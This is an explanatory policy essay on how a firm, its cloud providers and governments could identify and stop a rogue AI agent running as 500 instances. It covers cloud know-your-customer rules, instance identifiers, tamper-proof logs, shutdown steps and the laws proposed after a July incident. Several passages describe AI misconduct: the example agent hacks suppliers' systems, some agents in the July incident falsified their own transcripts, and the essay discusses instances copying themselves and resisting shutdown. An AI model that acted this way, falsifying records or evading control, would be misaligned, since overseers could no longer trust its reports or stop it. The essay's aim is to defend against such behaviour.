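Suppose a small firm licenses a model, keeps its own copy of the weights and builds an agent that negotiates prices with suppliers. The firm rents computers from a reseller, which buys capacity from three cloud providers. It starts 500 instances of the agent, with 200 in Singapore, 180 in Germany and 120 in Virginia. Each instance needs four GPUs, so the agent uses 2,000 in all. One weekend, the agent starts breaking into suppliers' computers to find out what they charge other customers.

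### Who can see the 500 instances

| | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each cloud provider | The reseller's account, the machines it rents, and their power and network use | The machines in its own data centres |
| The reseller | The firm's name and all the machines it rents | All 500 instances, by ending the firm's rental |
| The firm | The agent's tasks and logs | Every instance it knows about |
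| The model's developer | The licence it sold | Nothing directly, because the firm holds the weights |
| A government | Whatever companies report or it legally demands | Machines within its borders, usually through a court or regulator |

Only the firm and the reseller can see the whole agent. A provider can count the machines it rents out, but it can't tell from a bill how many instances are running on them or that two other providers are hosting the agent's other instances. If the agent has used a stolen password to rent more machines elsewhere, even the reseller's list of machines is incomplete.

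The developer could stop the agents much more easily if the firm used the model through the developer's own service. Every request would then go to the developer, which could refuse them all at once. The programs on the rented machines would keep running, but they would have no model to choose their next action.

### Cloud providers as regulators

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments regulate advanced AI partly through the companies that supply its computing. They compared these companies to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block some payments. Besides keeping AI systems secure, a provider would have three jobs:

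- As a record-keeper, it would store information about who rented what and for how long. Providers already collect most of this for billing.
- As a verifier, it would check who the customer is, what kind of work the machines are doing and how much computing they use.
- As an enforcer, it would slow down, suspend or cut off a customer that broke the rules.

In the example, records would lead investigators from the machines in Singapore to the reseller and then to the firm. Verification could probably show that the GPUs were running a finished model rather than training a new one. Enforcement is harder. Heim and colleagues considered it highly feasible to cut off an account, but this account belongs to the reseller, so closing it could also cut off the reseller's other customers. In 2024 a provider couldn't cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and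 colleagues hoped that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip, would eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

The proposal also concentrates on the largest users. A provider can work out the most computing a customer could have done from the number of chips and the rental time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the firm's limit for a 30-day month is

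2,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about twenty times as many as this agent uses. A system that looks for huge training runs would therefore probably miss the agent, although 500 instances can do a great deal of damage. A lower threshold would catch it but would also flag many ordinary businesses.

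Classifying the work automatically would produce mistakes. Heim and colleagues cite a program that distinguished types of AI work with 95 percent accuracy in tests, which would mean 500 mistakes in 10,000 jobs. They warn that this error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. Customers could also disguise their work or split it among providers, as criminals split large payments to avoid a bank's reporting limit. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to use the same standards and combine their reports. Otherwise, a large customer that split its work among three providers would look medium-sized to each of them.

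### Checking who rents the chips

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify their foreign customers. The companies and resellers would also have had monitoring and reporting duties, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An American firm could still have run the same agent without an identity check.

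The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as not finalised in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version appears to have followed.

The United States has moved further on the narrower problem of Chinese access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced ones but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau control such rentals, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November.

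The Bureau then acted without it. Its interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 chips.

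If the firm in the example had its headquarters in China, its 800 chips in Singapore would be over the limit, while its 720 in Germany would be just under it. But the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole. Lawyers would have to determine whether 500 instances of one agent link two data centres in this sense.

This rule covers access through an intermediary, so the reseller wouldn't hide the firm from it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed if their use changes. These provisions could make an agent much easier to trace.

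The rule may not survive in its present form. The Bureau had advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act as though it needed new powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether the Bureau has the authority to impose every part of the rule. Congress could settle this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were discussing chip controls for the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on China's remote access to the most advanced chips.

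All these measures depend on who the customer is. The November rule puts no limit on the chips that a firm headquartered in Ohio can rent, whatever the firm's agent does with them.

### Giving each instance a number

A customer whose identity is known may be running hundreds of instances, and only some of them may be causing trouble. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, argues that each instance should have its own identifier, much as an aircraft has a tail number that can be used to look up its maintenance and accident history. A user account isn't enough, because all of a customer's instances could be using the same one.

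A later paper by Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), suggests attaching more information to the number, such as a description of the system or a certificate that it has passed some test. Websites and companies that deal with an agent could check this information before trusting the agent. They would have a reason to insist on the number, since a supplier whose computers were broken into could use it to complain about the specific instance responsible. An internet address is less reliable because it may not identify a single instance.

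An identifier also lets investigators stop one instance, just as an operating system can stop one program without shutting down the computer. But if the fault is in the weights, they will want to stop the other 499 instances too. A useful identifier would therefore have one part that identifies the agent and another that identifies the instance.

Copying is a problem for any such scheme, because if an instance copies itself along with its identifier, the two instances appear to be one. An attacker can also steal an identifier. One defence is for a separate service to issue each instance a secret key and renew it every few minutes. If the same key turned up in Singapore and Virginia at once, the service could refuse to renew it. This works only where other companies refuse to deal with agents without a valid key.

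Companies already have some ways to identify and stop agents inside their own systems. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who started it, with access only to what its task requires. The company can then withdraw one agent's access. The specialists also suggest sending agents' actions through a gateway that checks for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in requests.

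The gateway is also a good place to keep an activity log of what each instance did and when. In the July incident some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so the log should be stored where the agents can't write to it. If each of the 500 instances uses a tool once a minute, the log grows by 720,000 entries a day. Nobody could read that many as they arrive, so software has to pick out the entries that need attention, and people will mostly use the log afterwards to work out what happened.

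Logs and identifiers are most useful if companies share reports. Suppose 30 suppliers notice break-ins from machines at three providers, and each supplier complains to the provider whose machines attacked it. Each provider may get about ten complaints and treat them as a small local problem. If all the complaints include the agent's identifier and go to one office, staff there will easily see that the three providers have the same problem. According to Lau and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, may expand the reporting of AI safety incidents.

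### Stopping all 500

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined how the United States could stop an agent that had escaped its operator's control. They arranged the possible responses in six steps, from the most precise to the crudest. For the firm's agent, the steps might go like this:

1. The firm notices the break-ins, unless the agent has given it false logs.
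2. The firm and the providers cancel the agent's passwords and disconnect it. This fails if it has created accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Here it can't, because the firm holds the weights.
4. The data centres switch off the machines. If an operator refuses or can't be reached, a court order could force it to act, but that takes time.
5. Network companies cut the data centres' connections. They have to find every one.
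6. A power company cuts the electricity. Backup generators may keep the machines running, as they did in two recent power failures at data centres.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly, and that if companies won't cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They consider only American law, which would directly reach 120 of the 500 instances. For the rest, the United States would need help from Germany and Singapore or from the companies. The fastest solution in this example would probably be to call the reseller, the only company outside the firm with a complete list of the firm's machines.

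The providers also need to act at almost the same time. Suppose the instances in Germany and Virginia stop within an hour, but the 200 in Singapore run for another day. If every instance, including each new copy, can rent machines for one more copy every six hours, there will be 3,200 by the end of that day. The agent would need money and working accounts to do this, which is a good reason to freeze both first. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown probably won't work against an agent that can move faster than people can find it and order one.

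Stopping every instance doesn't undo what the agents have already done. For example, a bank may already have received an instruction to pay a bill, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out. The article also describes August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that emergency controls may have to stop the agents' own programs and cut their links to the computers running their models.

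The firm could have practised this beforehand. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents can no longer use any system after an order to stop. It recommends that companies test agents as a group, which seems right given what happened in July. A good drill would also check for surviving copies.

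### What governments and companies did after July

The July incident led to several bills in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, write standards for controlling agents. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to quickly pass an AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. A House member introduced a bill of that name a week later.

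The Kill Switch Act comes closest to dealing with instances that are already running, but it places the duty on developers. That could work well for a model that runs only on the developer's machines. In the example, the developer would need to have built in a way to disable the firm's copy, such as an expiring licence key, and the firm might be able to remove that mechanism.

The European Commission has had a similar power since August 2026, when it gained authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine those that refuse. A recall could shut down running instances, but again only if the developer can disable its customers' copies.

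AI companies also paused some training, promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, and signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A pause can stop agents on a company's own machines, but none of these steps would have affected the firm's 500 instances. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's calls to slow down could become "performative restraint", because the companies still have much of the power to decide how others examine them. The worry is fair because nobody can enforce these promises, but letting evaluators in would at least give outsiders something to check the companies' accounts against.

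### Objections to closer control

Tighter control means monitoring customers more closely. Heim and colleagues argue that the loss of privacy would be limited, because the scheme would apply to a few large companies and use mostly technical data such as chip counts. This is convincing for training runs but less so for running agents, because a company's instances may be handling its own customers' medical questions or bank details. A provider that inspected the work closely enough to recognise a particular model might also see this private information.

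The scheme would also give more power to companies that already have a lot. Some of the biggest cloud providers develop AI themselves or partner with companies that do, so a provider might have to cut off a competitor, or might overlook a partner's violations. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover providers' own AI work as well, which is necessary but leaves them partly policing themselves. An independent regulator should decide whether to cut off a customer, except in emergencies, and the customer should be able to appeal.

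Other countries have a further reason to object, because a decision in Washington could cut off a German hospital, for example, from an American model it relied on. Concern about such an American "kill switch" was the main reaction abroad when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. The risk of being cut off gives governments a reason to build their own data centres, which would put more machines beyond the reach of American orders.

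None of this works well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone who runs one on their own computers has no cloud provider, and the developer can't recall it. Ben Hayum of CNAS, a Washington think tank, is concerned about "sovereign agents", which would obtain their own computing power, copy themselves and resist attempts to stop them. An agent might become one because someone told it to survive, or because its task could never end. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, Hayum wants stronger identity checks and payment controls, an international effort to limit the release of open weights, and liability for those who build such agents. Payment controls look especially useful, because an agent that can't pay for machines has to steal them, and theft gives somebody a reason to investigate.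 Limits on open weights would not affect copies people already have.

Finally, stopping a process might harm a mind that has interests. There would be a strong case that an upload has them, while nobody knows whether today's agents do. An operator can act without settling this question if it saves an instance's state before switching it off. For an agent with fixed weights, this takes little more than keeping its text and files, which investigators would want anyway. Saving an upload would take far more storage, and freezing one against its will could still wrong it, even if someone restarted it later. Deleting an upload would be much harder to justify than freezing it, because the emergency is over once it has stopped running.
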